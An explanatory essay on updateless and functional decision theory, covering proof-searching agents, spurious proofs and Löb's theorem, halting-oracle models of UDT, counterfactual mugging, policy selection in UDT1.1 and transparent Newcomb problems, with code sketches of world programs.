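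*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this second idea in a framework called MUPI. A MUPI agent is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and it links its beliefs about the two through functional similarities between itself and other agents. It can then treat its own action as evidence about theirs, without asking what would have happened if a deterministic algorithm had returned something else. The paper presents this as an advantage over functional decision theory, because that question still has no precise mathematical definition. The agent doesn't have to prove that another program is equivalent to its own, but it does need sensible beliefs about which programs resemble it.

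### From programs to theories

A LessWrong commenter objected that a program is different from the function it computes, and that an agent's preferences seem to concern the function. Two world programs might return the same result for every output the agent could give, yet an agent with limited resources may prove something about one that it can't prove about the other. It would then take one box in one version and both in the other, although the stakes are identical.

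Nesov replied that the program is the right object, since a world program takes no input and so defines a single value, and all that matters to the agent is how the program defines that value. If the agent takes one box, `world2()` returns the same number as a program that consists of the line `return 1000000`, but the agent can control only the result of `world2()`. This explains why the agent has to read the code and can't work from the value alone. It doesn't answer the objection, which was about two programs that depend on the agent in the same way and differ only in how hard that dependence is to see.

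In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov said that the world program would become "preference" in the next post and would no longer have to be a program. That post, from October 2010, starts from a formal theory, meaning a language with axioms from which a reasoner can prove things. Nesov adds one symbol for the agent's actual action and another for the actual outcome. The agent's code defines the action symbol, and any set of axioms can define the outcome symbol, so the outcome can be a real number or an infinite set as well as the result of a computation. Nesov calls the axioms that define how good the actual outcome is "preference". Since people can write axioms about anything, Nesov concludes that nothing is in principle exempt from ambient control, although many things will turn out the same whatever a given agent does.

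This makes the description of the world less arbitrary, because its author no longer has to pick an algorithm. The commenter welcomed that but pointed out that the author must still choose among many deductive systems. An agent with limited time may also prove more with one set of axioms than with another that implies the same theorems.

The engineer's formula reappears in Nesov's account, but at the end of the reasoning. If the agent can prove how good the outcome of each available action would be, those results together form a function from actions to values. Nesov calls this the utility function, and most of the agent's work is finding it.

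## How an agent can work out the consequences of its output by proof

Dai's agent uses an unspecified mathematical intuition to find how the outcome depends on its action. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev's agent searches for mathematical proofs instead.

### The algorithm

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check whether a string of symbols is a proof, so it can find every proof up to a given length by generating all strings up to that length and keeping those that pass the check. Most of the agents below use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and their runs, so an agent can also use these axioms to prove statements about programs.

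Slepnev's agent has access to its own source code and to that of `world()`. It works in three steps:

1. It generates every proof up to a fixed maximum length.
2. It collects the theorems of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`", where A is an action and U is a number.
3. It finds the theorem with the highest U and returns the A in that theorem.

If the search finds no such theorem, the agent can return zero or pick at random. One reader worried that an agent facing a copy of itself would never finish, because each would have to run the other. But the agent proves things about the two programs without running them, so it stops when it has gone through all the proofs.

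In Newcomb's problem, the search finds short proofs of "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000000`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`". Both follow the same steps as substitution, and neither uses the agent's own code. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1.

The proof search is worth the extra work in Nesov's `world2()`, where the predictor runs `agent2()`. If there is a short enough proof that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same value, the search will find it and use it to connect the action to the contents of the box, without anyone having to tell the agent to look at `agent2()`.

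### Why false premises do no harm

The agent returns 1, so the premise `agent()==2` is false, and an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true whatever its conclusion. It is therefore true that if `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 1,000, and also that it returns a billion.

An agent therefore can't choose by comparing all the true statements of this kind. A reader of Slepnev's post tried to turn the agent's rule into an axiom, roughly that if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent doesn't take the other. Nesov derived a contradiction from it. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets the million. Then "two-boxing implies a billion" is true because its premise is false, so by the axiom the agent doesn't take one box.

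Slepnev's agent avoids this by comparing only the statements that it can prove. Suppose it could prove both that returning 2 implies that `world()` returns 1,000 and that it implies 2,000. `world()` can't return both, so the agent could prove that returning 2 leads to a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so with a few more steps the agent could prove that returning 2 implies a billion. If that were the highest number on its list, the agent would return 2. The premise would then be true, but `world()` would return 1,000, so the agent would have proved something false. This can't happen if its axioms are *sound*, meaning that everything provable from them is true. The agent therefore never finds a second value for any action, as long as its length limit leaves room for the extra steps.

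For much the same reason, the agent can't prove beforehand what it will do. A proof that it returns 1 would also show that it doesn't return 2. From there it could prove that if it returns 2, it gets a billion, and so it would return 2. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* noted one possible exception, a proof so close to the maximum length that the agent has no room to extend it. An outsider can prove what the agent will do, but only by assuming that the agent's axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't use the outsider's argument.

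This is how the agent can know its own code completely and still treat both actions as open. Slepnev considers this a workable account of what an agent "could" do, but only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Slepnev warns that an agent that reasons this way about a different agent "will fail miserably".

One commenter pointed out that the argument guarantees the proved value is correct only for the action the agent chooses. It doesn't show that `world()` would have returned 1,000 if the agent had returned 2, and it gives that claim no meaning beyond the fact that the search found the theorem.

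### A proof that makes itself true

The gap matters in a problem that looks too easy to go wrong. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants money:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5: return 5
```

Slepnev's agent takes the $10 if its limit allows the easy proof that taking $10 yields 10. If it took the $5 instead, it could prove no value except 5 for that action from sound axioms, so it would have chosen 5 over the 10 on its list. This argument assumes that the agent finishes its search and picks the action with the highest number it found.

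Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that searches in another way. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If `agent()` returns 5, `world()` returns *x*, and if `agent()` returns 10, `world()` returns *y*."

If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the $5, even though the rule seems cautious because it gives up the $10 only when there is a proof that the $5 is worth more.

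The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if there is a proof of some statement P, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. So although a proof is supposed to establish truth, a formal system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It can do so only for the statements that it can prove anyway.

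Let P be the statement "if `agent()` returns 5, `world()` returns 5, and if `agent()` returns 10, `world()` returns 0". The second half looks plainly wrong. The argument for P goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. With a long enough search, the agent finds a proof in which the $5 is worth more, so it returns 5.
2. `world()` then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
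4. Hence, if there is a proof of P, P is true. The formal system can establish this by reading the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, though it contains no mistake. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the spurious proof.

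Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but an agent that can actually run has to stop searching at some point. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version for proofs of bounded length, based on four assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can reason about its own proofs. One assumption was that the system can check a proof using a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker result, that the second proof's length grows as a polynomial in the first's, and shows that this is enough for the theorem. The paper applies the theorem to programs that cooperate after finding proofs about each other, but self-fulfilling proofs of the $5 kind depend on the same sort of reasoning.

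### When a search goes wrong

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated", because their agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would accept the first proof that compared the two bills, whichever bill it favored. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here, since the natural proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

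Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless agents. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) presents a case in which somebody else supplies the proof. Slepnev, whose LessWrong user name is cousin_it, had suggested two years earlier that a realistic agent might accept proofs, perhaps by reading books on game theory, instead of searching for them all. In the 2012 example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent receives a proof as its input, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

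The proof comes from a program named Q, which searches all possible proofs but accepts only one that favours action 1. Such a proof would lead the agent to take action 1, which would make the proof's conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks it, finds it valid, and gets 5. Nesov observed that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs. Checking that proofs are valid does not protect the agent from someone who chooses which valid proofs it sees.

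The same thing could happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose the branch of the world program that returns 10 first runs a long calculation. The natural proof has to follow that calculation, so it gets longer too, while the spurious proof can ignore the branch. An agent designed to start with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent would make the right choice for a bad reason, and a test that looked only at its choices wouldn't reveal the fault.

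*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out which searches are vulnerable when the agent knows the order in which it searches. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose it tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it takes the $5, it could prove that taking the $10 implies a payoff of 0, so it would record 0 before trying 10 and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does take the $5.

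Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that this agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is less than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. The agent can make this mistake only if it knows its own search order, because it needs that knowledge to get from "there is a proof" to "I will find this proof first".

### Taking the action one has proved one won't take

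Nesov devised a fix in 2011. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People in the field call this *playing chicken with the universe*, after the game in which two drivers drive towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

If the axioms are sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it won't take the $10 would cause it to take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false, and sound axioms allow no such proof. The same reasoning rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 implies 0. It is easy to prove from the world program that taking the $10 implies 10, and the two proofs together would show that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it. A proof of P would now make P false, and step 4 of the argument for P would fail.

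A computer can apply the rule to proofs up to some maximum length. This guarantees only that no proof within the limit rules out an action. To exclude every spurious payoff the agent might find, the limit must be long enough to cover the natural proof, the spurious proof and the few steps that combine them. The length needed depends on the world program, so no single limit is enough for every world.

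Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, removes the limit by giving the agent something that no computer can have. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. To find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, the agent asks the oracle about a program that goes through all proofs and stops when it finds one for that statement. The agent follows three rules:

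1. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff that the system proves for each action. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

For Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world program's code that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000. Slepnev then shows that it proves no other payoffs. If it also proved that one-boxing implies $42, the two payoffs for one-boxing would contradict each other, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the first rule, the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do that, so the agent finds only the original two payoffs and takes one box. The same proof works for identical twins. The system can't itself prove that it finds no other payoffs, because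 the proof assumes that the system is sound.

In this model the agent takes the action that the formal system proves to be best, if there is one. Slepnev's earlier agent couldn't guarantee this, because its limit on proof length was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program. According to a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the time-limited versions came first, and the oracle was introduced mainly to remove the arbitrary limit.

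However, nobody can run the program. It serves as a definition of a good choice, against which to judge the programs that people can run. The definition covers only worlds in which every action has a provable payoff. In 2011 Slepnev had no approach to games between players with different payoffs. An agent this powerful can also lose by proving too much about a weaker predictor.

Benson-Tilsen has other reservations about the rule. The agent seems to deliberately undermine its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for this class of simple agents, trying the highest possible payoff first for each action is the only search order that guarantees the best result in every such world. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, since an agent that could prove it won't take an action could also prove the highest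 payoff for that action.

### Reasoning about somebody else's program

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use an algorithm of this kind. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof. If there is no such proof for any action, it moves on to the next best outcome. This search also requires a halting oracle.

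When the algorithm evaluates its own choice, it gets the best outcome that it can provably attain, but it can go wrong when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code only returns Low. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action available, although High is worth more.

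The algorithm is safe when reasoning about its own choices only because a proof about an action can change what it does. It has no such protection when reasoning about a program that always returns Low, since no proof can change that program's output. A person looking at the three options sees immediately that High would have been best, and the proof method doesn't capture that understanding, even though it gives good decisions.

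### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent in a complicated world will rarely be able to prove what its payoffs are, so it would be natural for it to use probabilities. One commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had hoped to judge a module that assigns such probabilities by how little probability it gives to false statements. The commenter realized this wouldn't work after considering the world that returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, where a module that steers the agent to action 2 would get an excellent score.

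Slepnev concluded that a module can be completely truthful and still "evil", because true statements aren't the same as provable ones. Slepnev's own agent would find the proof that action 1 implies 1000 and choose correctly. But the example of Q shows that provability isn't enough either. A useful statement about an untaken action has to be true because of how the world responds to that action, not because the agent doesn't take it.

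Nobody in these discussions managed to define that difference. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring an implication if its shortest proof works by disproving the premise or by proving the conclusion on its own. Slepnev replied that somebody could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Another idea is to keep the agent uncertain of its own action. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty is enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 bills can still apply the spurious reasoning to that case. Even when uncertainty gives an action some probability, the agent may still misjudge the action's consequences. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it imagines itself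 damaged. If it goes left for that reason, it has misjudged the path on the right.

An agent can instead learn the consequences by sometimes trying each action at random. This works only if it can't predict when it is about to experiment. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one, a rule that closely resembles Nesov's. The method can still go wrong. In their example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly. An applicant that learned from this to steal routinely wouldn't get the job.

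Randomness causes a further difficulty when a world program calls the agent twice, as in Newcomb's problem. cousin_it pointed out in the comments that both calls would have to use the same random source. If each has its own, a random change to the choice does not change the prediction, and the agent reasons much like a CDT agent. But giving the calls a shared source amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which is part of what it was meant to discover by proof search.

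### Supposing the impossible

Soares and Fallenstein trace these difficulties to the lack of a theory of *counterpossibles*, which are suppositions that contradict logic. Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. For example, people can work out how the Internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, which would mean, roughly, that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. That reasoning would still seem to make sense if someone proved that P and NP differ. Yet in formal logic every conclusion follows from a false mathematical statement, so no conclusion is better supported than any other.

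An agent that evaluates an action it won't take has to reason from an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in such a case, and how that would affect other programs. Proof search avoids these questions when the agent's choice depends on the proofs, but an agent that uses expected utility has to assign probabilities under the impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein weren't certain that a satisfactory general method for doing this exists.

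The later theories have the same problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, acknowledge that a full specification of functional decision theory needs an account of what follows from logically impossible premises. Więckowski (2025), in *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, develops formal rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions, but the rules are for reasoning in general, not for agents embedded in programs.

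Benson-Tilsen left open whether an agent would keep the rule of playing chicken, but there has been more progress on the general question of whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, and ran into obstacles from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches first results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, including several versions of UDT. Such an agent doesn't have to prove that its future self is reliable, but it still needs expected payoffs for the actions it doesn't take.

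Ordinary game theory assumes that if one player acted differently, the others would act as before. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces this with an assumption, stated as part of the problem, about how the players' policies are related. It defines an equilibrium as a set of policies in which each is the best response under that assumption. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The definition requires everyone to agree on how to evaluate a different choice, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this.

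## Calls with inputs: policies, counterfactual mugging and weights over worlds

Most of the agents so far took no input, so every call to them returned the same output. An agent that first learns how a coin landed, or what is in a box, is a function S(X) that can return different outputs for different inputs. Two calls are sure to return the same output only if they pass the same input. The agent must also choose an output for every input that a world program might pass, not just a single output.

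### Counterfactual mugging as a program

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a coin decides whether Omega asks for $100 or offers $10,000 to players who it predicts would have paid. Dai wrote this as a program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. With a shorter variable name and an extra last line that returns the balance, it reads:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
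            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
```

Omega asks for the money on tails in Nesov's version and on heads in Dai's. The agent has no control over `coin`, which is shorthand for two world programs, P("heads") and P("tails"). The agent starts with $100 in both programs.

P("heads") runs S with the input "heads" and takes $100 if S agrees to give it. P("tails") runs `Omega_Predict`, which takes the agent's program and the input "heads" and predicts what the agent would have done on heads. P("tails") never runs S with the input "tails", because Omega has nothing to ask the agent on tails. Dai didn't write out the code of `Omega_Predict`. If the predictor is perfect, it returns whatever S("heads") returns, so substitution works as it did for Newcomb's problem.

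| S("heads") returns | P("heads") returns | P("tails") returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. The difference of $4,950 is the expected gain Nesov calculated in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Dai's agent pays even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as paying makes the favourable forecast sufficiently more likely.

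### What the agent does with its observation

An agent that follows the textbook procedure refuses to pay, because it learns that the coin landed heads, lowers the probability of tails to zero, and compares losing $0 with losing $100. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws decision problems as trees and shows this update by greying out every branch that doesn't pass through the agent's present situation.

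When Dai's agent receives "heads", it looks through both world programs for places that depend on what S returns for that input. It finds one in each, and both programs keep their weight of one half. If there were a third program with no such place, it would add the same amount to the score of either output, so the agent could ignore it. Dai notes that ignoring a program doesn't require setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest. The input only determines which of its outputs the agent is choosing, and therefore which parts of which worlds the choice affects.

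AlephNeil reduces the theory to one instruction, which is to choose the strategy with the highest *unconditional* expected utility. A story from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why "unconditional" matters. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him there. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left in the desert, 10 to reaching town without paying, and 9 to reaching town and paying. A hitchhiker who conditions on already being in town compares 10 with 9 and keeps the money. Without conditioning, paying yields 9 and not paying yields 0, because the driver leaves behind hitchhikers who wouldn't pay.

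### How ordinary learning comes back

Dai used an example to address the concern that an agent like this can't learn from experience. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability *p* that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ *p* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *p*) if it is white. These scores are never above zero, and confident mistakes get the lowest ones.

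The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls, and Dai lets it range over all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders. Before each draw, the program calls S with the list of colours drawn so far. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red and the next two are white, and the agent's first five answers are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and 0.5. Each answer is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer an agent that updated on each draw would give. The total score for the run is about −7.98. An agent that ignored its input and always answered 0.5 would score −10.

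Nobody programmed this agent to update. Take any history that leaves *r* red and *w* white balls in the urn. Only the orders that begin with that history call S with it. Among those orders, the next ball is red in *r* cases out of every *r* + *w*, so the agent's answer *p* contributes an average of

(*r* · log₂ *p* + *w* · log₂(1 − *p*)) / (*r* + *w*).

This is largest when *p* = *r*/(*r* + *w*). The other orders never use this answer, so they don't affect which *p* is best. The agent gets the conditional probability by maximizing an unconditional average. Dai adds that the agent could also get close by generating random functions from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best.

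The philosopher William MacAskill overlooked this in one objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines someone who thought they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but found after tasting both that they prefer hummus. He argues that an agent that maximizes expected utility by its old probabilities would still order avocado. Abram Demski replied in the comments that liking hummus and liking avocado are separate inputs. The policy "order whichever you turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the old probabilities.

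Updating and not updating therefore lead to the same answers in the urn, where the outcome in each order never depends on the agent's answer to a history that didn't occur in that order. They lead to different answers in counterfactual mugging because P("tails") depends on what S returns for "heads", an input that a player in the tails world never receives.

### Choosing one output or a whole policy

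*Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, published in February 2010, reports a flaw in Dai's 2009 rule. Suppose somebody makes two copies of an agent, numbers them 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must pick A or B without communicating, and they receive a reward only if they pick differently.

```
def copies():
    return 1 if S(1) != S(2) else 0
```

Under the 2009 rule, the agent takes its input and finds the best output *for that input*. Whether A or B is better for copy 1 depends on what S(2) returns, and copy 2 faces the same question about S(1). If each copy expects the other to reason as it does and return the same letter, A and B both look worthless, and the copies have to break a tie. If their shared code breaks ties alphabetically, both return A and get nothing. Copy 1 would do fine if it happened to conclude, using its mathematical intuition,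 that copy 2 would pick B, but the rule gives it no reason to think so.

The problem is easy for a person who can write out the whole plan. There are four policies, and two of them win: "1 picks A, 2 picks B" and the reverse. Dai had already been thinking in terms of policies. In a passage that Dai quoted years later under the post *UDT1.01* (2024), Dai explains that the agent in earlier examples had in effect found the best function from inputs to outputs and then returned that function's output. The written rule optimized only a single output, and Dai had assumed that the best function would "somehow fall out of" it.

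The repair is to choose the function explicitly. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the repaired algorithm, which people call UDT1.1. Before looking at its input, the agent scores every possible function *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E),

This is Dai's original sum with a whole function in place of a single output. M(*f*, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to the list of histories E if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the function *f*\* with the highest score, and only then reads its input X and returns *f*\*(X). Both numbered copies do the same calculation on the same information, so they arrive at the same *f*\*, even if they have to break a tie between the two winning policies. Each copy then looks up the entry for its own number.

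A failure to coordinate can also leave the agent with the worse of two prizes. In an example from LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Let *q* be the agent's probability that it would have chosen $10 on the other result. Choosing $10 is then worth 10*q*, and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*). If *q* is above two thirds, an agent that picks one output at a time takes the $10 in both cases, as it thought likely. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and takes the $20.

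*UDT1.01* explains the failure with game theory. The agent's possible situations are like players who all want the same thing but move separately. "Everybody takes $10" is an equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone, yet everybody would be better off at $20. The players can be sure of the best result only if something chooses all their moves together.

Comparing every policy takes a lot of computation. According to *UDT1.01*, the number of policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the game. If the agent acts at ten successive steps and learns one of two things between each step and the next, there are 1,023 different histories on which it might have to act. With two actions available at each, it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy somebody could devise a world where that policy does well and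 all others do badly.

### A game with one player

*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2014) represents a decision problem as a tree, a notation game theorists already used for problems of this kind. At some nodes chance picks the branch, with given odds, and at others the player does. Every complete path ends in a payoff. Nodes that the player can't tell apart form an *information set*, and the player must follow the same strategy at all of them. An information set corresponds to an input, and a strategy for the whole tree is a policy. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the root.

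The tree for counterfactual mugging begins with the coin flip. On the heads branch, the player decides whether to pay. On the tails branch, Omega's simulation of the player has a decision node. The simulation also receives the input "heads", so both nodes belong to one information set and the player pays at both or at neither. AlephNeil had argued earlier that, in decision theory, a predictor linked to the player in this way is equivalent to another node at which the player chooses. Slepnev reports that some people accept a node for the simulation, while others find that this raises confusing questions about what the player is observing.

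In response to MacAskill's critique, Demski points out that this is ordinary game theory with one requirement removed. Game theorists usually require a strategy to remain the best one from every later point in the game. Once the coin has landed heads, refusing is best, so this requirement rules out paying. UDT requires only that the strategy be best from the start of the game.

Slepnev's model lets the player toss a fresh coin at each node. Scott Garrabrant questioned that assumption in the comments with a variant of the two-copies problem in which the copies aren't given numbers. Both copies receive the same input, and they must pick different letters. A deterministic program can't win, because S(X) is the same in both places. Copies that can toss independent coins win half the time. Garrabrant thought that whether a given agent is deterministic or can toss independent coins is an empirical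 question, and Slepnev admitted not knowing which is true of humans.

The tree also has no good way to represent a coin whose result the player could calculate, such as a digit of π. A program can include the calculation itself, but the agent then has to reason about logical facts it hasn't worked out yet.

### What the predictor shows the agent

Newcomb's problem has a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The player can see whether the million is there before choosing. A translation into code needs a decision that the story, told quickly, leaves out. The predictor has to run S on something, and the player's real observation doesn't exist yet, since it depends on the forecast. One possibility is to run S on the input "full":

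```
def transparent():
    box2 = 1000000 if S("full") == 1 else 0
    view = "full" if box2 > 0 else "empty"
    return box2 + (1000 if S(view) == 2 else 0)
```

As before, 1 means taking only the box that may hold the million, and 2 means taking both. Changing `S("full")` in the first line to `S("empty")` gives a different problem, though "a perfect predictor fills the box for one-boxers" could describe both.

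| If it sees a full box | If it sees an empty box | Payout when the predictor passes "full" | Payout when the predictor passes "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| takes both | takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent should leave the visible $1,000 when the other box is full. In the second version, it should take both boxes when it sees the million and leave the $1,000 when it sees that the other box is empty. An agent with this policy gets $1,001,000, which a player can never get from Slepnev's original `world()`. In every row, the predictor correctly forecasts what S returns for the input that the predictor passed to it.

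A third possibility is that the predictor forecasts what the player will do on seeing whatever is actually there. The first line would then have to pass `view` to S before the second line has computed it, so the program can't run as written. Even apart from the program, if the agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and one when it doesn't, no way of filling the box makes the forecast right. If it does the opposite, the forecast is right whether the box is full or empty, so the story doesn't determine which it will be. According to a comment by Slepnev, Drescher's original formulation avoids these problems by having the simulated agent see both boxes full. The predictor may then pass "full" to S and leave the box empty, which raises the separate question of whether it has told the simulated agent something false.

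In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz uses transparent boxes to argue against that theory, objecting that the player can see the million and the theory treats this as irrelevant. In the program above, the policy can depend on what the player sees, with one output for "full" and another for "empty". But the agent evaluates its output for "full" by the effect on the first line as well as the last, and a player looking at the million may well feel that the first line is already over. Putting the problem into code doesn't remove that feeling or show that it is mistaken.

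### Where the weights come from

Dai's two programs each get a weight of one half because the coin in the problem is assumed to be fair. Most examples in this literature also come with the odds given. An agent in the real universe isn't given the odds, so its designer needs a general way to weight programs. One proposal is a simplicity prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another then gets about a thousandth of its weight.

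The weights can represent the agent's preferences, as Dai introduced them, rather than its degrees of belief. Dai also recommended, as a default, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If that is right, every world program is real, and a weight can't be the probability that a program is the real one, but it can still express how much the agent cares about what happens there. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, since a weight of one half on P("tails") multiplies the $10,100 either way. But evidence about which world the agent is in bears directly on its beliefs and need not change what it cares about.

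Whether the agent should pay depends on the weights. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent gives weight *p* to a world with No-mega and 1 − *p* to Nesov's story, then, leaving aside the $100 it starts with, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* exceeds about 33%. Someone objected that a player who has just met Omega knows that Omega exists and has no such evidence for No-mega. Another commenter pointed out that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use evidence in that way. The choice should depend on whether, before any observation, worlds in which Omega makes the offer had more weight than worlds in which No-mega secretly checks how the agent would answer it. That seems likely, but it can't be checked with Dai's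 program `P(coin)`, which leaves No-mega out.

*UDT1.01* makes a broader complaint about the weights. To choose a policy at the start, the agent needs to know how its surroundings would respond to every policy it might adopt. In a toy problem, whoever poses the problem writes this down. In a realistic one, it is an enormous amount of data, which an ordinary agent would have had to learn but the updateless agent somehow has from the beginning. *UDT1.01* attributes much of the slow progress on UDT to vagueness about where this information comes from, and proposes considering only a class of worlds with enough structure for an agent to learn about.

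### Paying after the coin has landed

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* objected that the expected gain of $4,950 no longer applies when Omega asks for payment, because the player has already lost the toss. Paying can't raise the chance of getting the $10,000, because that chance is now zero and the game won't happen again. Nesov conceded that paying looks absurd at that point. A player who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega, but Nesov's player hears of the game only after the toss.

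One commenter replied by reversing the case, so that Omega says, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated asking you for $100, and you refused." Anyone who heard this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and someone who wants to be that sort of person should pay when asked.

The objector can accept the first half of this reply and reject the second. A disposition may be good to have even if it sometimes leads to a bad act, and the player now has to decide on the act. Agents that follow the older theories, CDT and EDT, are in this position. According to LessWrong's entry, a CDT agent would bind itself to pay if it could do so before Omega scanned it, but not afterwards, even if nobody had seen the coin yet. An EDT agent would still commit after the scan, until it learned the result, provided it thought its decision was correlated with the simulation's. Both refuse to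 pay after seeing that the coin landed on the losing side. A UDT agent pays whenever Omega asks, whether or not it had an earlier chance to commit.

That is a strong argument for somebody who is writing an agent's code before the toss. It has less force for a player who never signed anything and is holding the $100. Such a player could say that `P(coin)` is out of date and offer another program:

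```
def after_heads():
    return 0 if S("heads") == "give $100" else 100
```

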